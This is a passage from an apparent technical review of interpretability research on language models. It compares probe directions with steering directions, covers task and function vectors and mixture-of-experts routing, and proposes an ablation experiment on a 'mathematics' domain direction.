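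The result is weaker than it looks, because the measure is noisy. Agarwal can barely distinguish differences of 0.005 to 0.015 from random variation in the generated text, and some of her other results suggest that the noise is larger. In Llama, the direction built from the first token detects academic tone no better than chance, yet steering along it changed the measure by −0.054, a slightly larger change than the +0.044 from a direction that detects the tone almost perfectly. Steering towards bureaucratic style made Llama's text less bureaucratic by this measure. It is also unclear exactly what the published numbers are, because the caption of the full table expands SCP as "signed confidence percentile".

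Another problem is that Agarwal steered at layers chosen for detection. In Llama this was the last layer, where the added vector can only shift the scores for the next token. Such a shift favours the same tokens throughout the text, but documentation needs different tokens at different points. The shift might also explain why one property did respond in Llama. Steering towards numerical precision raised the measure by 0.07 on average, and raising the scores of digits may be enough for that. But Agarwal steered the other two models at earlier layers, and code documentation didn't respond there either.

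She concludes that the gap between detection and steering reflects a "fundamental representational limit". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a mean difference chosen for detection is often a poor way to change the text. A stronger test would use more prompts, try several layers, and compare against random directions.

### The best probe is not the best push

In November 2026 Sadeghi and Becker published a more careful comparison. They tested a whole family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in their three models:

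w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the difference between the two class means, Σ measures how much examples vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to classification, because it downweights coordinates that vary a lot within a class. The direction becomes the plain mean difference when λ is very large.

An example with two coordinates shows why the best direction for classifying prompts can be less effective for steering the model. Suppose the difference between the class means, Δμ, is (2, 1), and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. The best classifier's direction is then (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), which relies mostly on the second coordinate because it is less noisy. If the classes are normally distributed, this direction has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the mean difference. But a push along the classifier's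 direction moves the vector only 55% as far along the mean difference as a push of the same length along the mean difference itself. If the model's behaviour follows the mean difference, pushing along the classifier's direction will therefore change that behaviour less, even though the classifier is more accurate.

Strong steering can disrupt a model in general, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect. They measured the side effect as the average change in next-token predictions after 200 unrelated sentences. In all three models and for both properties, the best direction for classification was closer to the classifier's end, while the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference. Classification peaked at an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 and fell to 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference.

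The steering gap depended on the property. Steering along the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference for truthfulness, but 99% to 111% for sentiment. An intermediate direction had a larger effect on sentiment, by 27% to 56%, but most of this gain disappeared when the texts used for fitting and steering matched. The best probe's direction differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

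These are closed-form directions rather than trained probes, and the properties aren't domains. Still, the result is a reason not to reuse Avg-Linear's weights as a steering direction. If steering with those weights failed, the model might still use information about the domain along a different direction.

The same paper also has a positive result for a property of the prompt. Sadeghi and Becker took hidden states at the last token of factual questions, before the model answered, and computed a direction separating questions the model can't answer from those it can. Pushing the hidden states towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer more often. On questions where they had been giving varying wrong answers, the increase was 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, against 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same side effect. But the labels came from the models'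 own answers, and most of the "unknown" examples were questions they already declined. A direction built from such labels is more likely to control a model's behaviour than one built from dataset names.

### Vectors that make a model do a task

The strongest evidence that models use information that a probe can read comes from prompts that demonstrate a task with examples. A prompt might list "hot → cold", "tall → short" and then "early →". It contains no instruction, so the model has to infer from the pairs that it should give the opposite of "early".

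Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took one layer's hidden state at the last arrow of such a prompt and patched it into a prompt with a new word and an arrow but no examples. The model often performed the task on the new word. They called the copied state a task vector.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of the model responsible for performing a task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) summarises their method. They identified the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that most affected the model's success at the task, averaged each head's output at the final token over many prompts for that task, and summed the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to a hidden state can make the model perform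 the task in a prompt without examples, and even in ordinary prose.

Later work has supported and narrowed the basic finding. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports intervention results that fit a similar account of function vectors, in which signals from each example add up and attention gives more weight to the examples that best reveal the task.

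The vectors seem to be useful only when taken from certain positions. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from different tokens of prompts with eight examples. On 14 simple tasks, the vectors worked mainly when they came from the colon just before an answer. The paper also reports that in Gemma 3 models, function vectors did not trigger tasks at all in prompts without examples. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that these experiments don't by themselves show whether the vector represents a fixed direction for the task or a change that depends on the particular input.

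The model may not use the domain the way it uses the task. After "early →", it can't choose between "late" and a French translation without knowing the task, and the examples are its only evidence of what the task is. In contrast, nearly every token provides evidence of the domain, and a model can predict a closing bracket from an open one, or a number after an equals sign, without an overall label such as "code" or "mathematics".

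Success is also harder to define for domains. A task vector works if the model answers "late". If someone copies a "mathematics" vector into the model's hidden states for a recipe, no single next token is correct, and the change might be a small shift across thousands of token probabilities. The requests in the previous section are closer to these tasks than domains are. If a vector made the model treat a request for a circle's area as a request for a program, that would be evidence that the model acts on task identity.

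### Routing inside mixture-of-experts models

Some language models have classifiers of their own. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for every token. The router computes

softmax(Wh)

from the token's hidden state h and uses the highest-scoring experts. Apart from the missing constant term, this is the formula for a linear probe. But the model certainly uses the router's result, because it determines which weights process the token.

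The choice of experts varies with domain, though researchers disagree about whether the domain is the cause. Code contains many brackets, and a router that responded only to individual tokens would also treat code differently. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts of six models to find out more. They scored each unit, or neuron, by

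√( Σ (p a)² ) × ‖w‖

where p is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert for a token, a is the neuron's activation, and w is the vector it adds to the output. The sum runs over all the tokens in a sample of text.

They then compared the top 6.25% of neurons across samples of chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Most of that difference remained when they considered only tokens that occur in every domain, so vocabulary doesn't explain all of it. Multiple-choice and free-form prompts on the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons, so format mattered too.

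Zhou and colleagues also disabled a domain's top neurons and found that the model relies on them. That doesn't show that the neurons matter more for one domain than for the others, though. Only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to it, so removing them all could damage other abilities as well. (Some of the sharing is between two formats of the same subject.)

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much disrupting a domain's neurons lowers accuracy on that domain's tasks and on other tasks, for language, formal reasoning, physics and social reasoning. Replacing the values of the top 0.1% of language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on language tasks and by 0.46 points on tasks from the other domains. The other three domains showed the same pattern. Models can therefore have parts that matter much more for one domain than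 for others. These results don't show that a domain label like the one the probe reads activates those parts, because each neuron could respond to its own local cues.

Changing the routing can change what a model does. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) trained linear probes on router scores to tell whether a model was planning, deriving or checking its work. They then forced selected experts on or off. The models wrote a median of 30.4% fewer tokens, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts made the answers longer in 14 of 16 settings. This is strong evidence that the choice of experts matters, but the probes identified steps in reasoning, which occur in every domain.

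Two smaller studies involve domains more directly. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) gave the routers a memory that carries over from layer to layer. Erasing selected entries from this memory changed both the later routing and the model's output probabilities. The intervention used only 24 sequences per model family, about eight each of prose, code and mathematics, which is too few to show reliably whether the effect differs by domain.

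*Directional Routing in Transformers* (Taylor, 2026) describes a model with 433 million weights that has a router in every layer, though it isn't a mixture of experts. The router averages the token vectors and passes the result through a small neural network, much as Avg-MLP does. This network controls how much of certain directions the model removes from each attention head's output. In the first layer, these amounts differ clearly between mathematics, code, prose and factual text. They were enough to identify the domain of 23 out of 24 texts, although Taylor notes that the sample is too small for statistical claims.

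When Taylor swapped the settings for code and prose in the early layers, the loss rose by 5.5. The same swap in the late layers raised it by less than 0.2. But switching off the router in either of the first two layers slightly improved the model's predictions, so the wrong domain's settings can evidently do harm even where the model predicts well without any. These results come from a single training run, and ordinary models don't have this router.

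### An experiment on the domain direction

A direct test would remove the mathematics direction from an ordinary model such as Qwen3-8B and measure the effect on its predictions. The experimenter would collect texts from several datasets per domain and, at each layer, compute

v = mean vector for mathematics − mean vector for the other two domains

and rescale it to length 1. The next step is to remove v from every token's vector at every layer and record the next-token loss on new texts from each domain. Loss is a better measure here than generated text because it needs no separate scorer and gives a result for every token. A thousand texts of 300 tokens each would give about 300,000 measurements.

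The experimenter would repeat this with random directions and compare the increases in loss. Since an ordinary random direction removes so little, some of the random directions should account for as much of the variation in the hidden states as v does. The table gives three possible outcomes, with invented numbers for the extra loss compared with these matched directions:

| Mathematics | General text | Code | Likely explanation |
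|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | The model relies on this direction for mathematics |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | Removal damages something that all three domains need |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | The model doesn't need the direction, or has the information elsewhere |

Removing v alone would not hide the domain completely, because general text and code would still differ along another direction, with the mean for mathematics halfway between their means. To remove all the differences between the three means, the experimenter would have to remove two directions. The experimenter would then have to train a new probe to check that the domain is no longer readable.

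Even the first outcome could have a shallow cause. The direction might help the model represent mathematical symbols, so removing it would raise the loss on mathematics even if the model never used the domain itself. Testing words that occur in several domains would help separate these explanations. For example, "return" is often followed by "to" or "home" in prose, but usually by a variable name or a value in Python. If removing the code direction made the model predict "to" after "return" in the middle of a program, the model must have been using that direction to distinguish code from prose.
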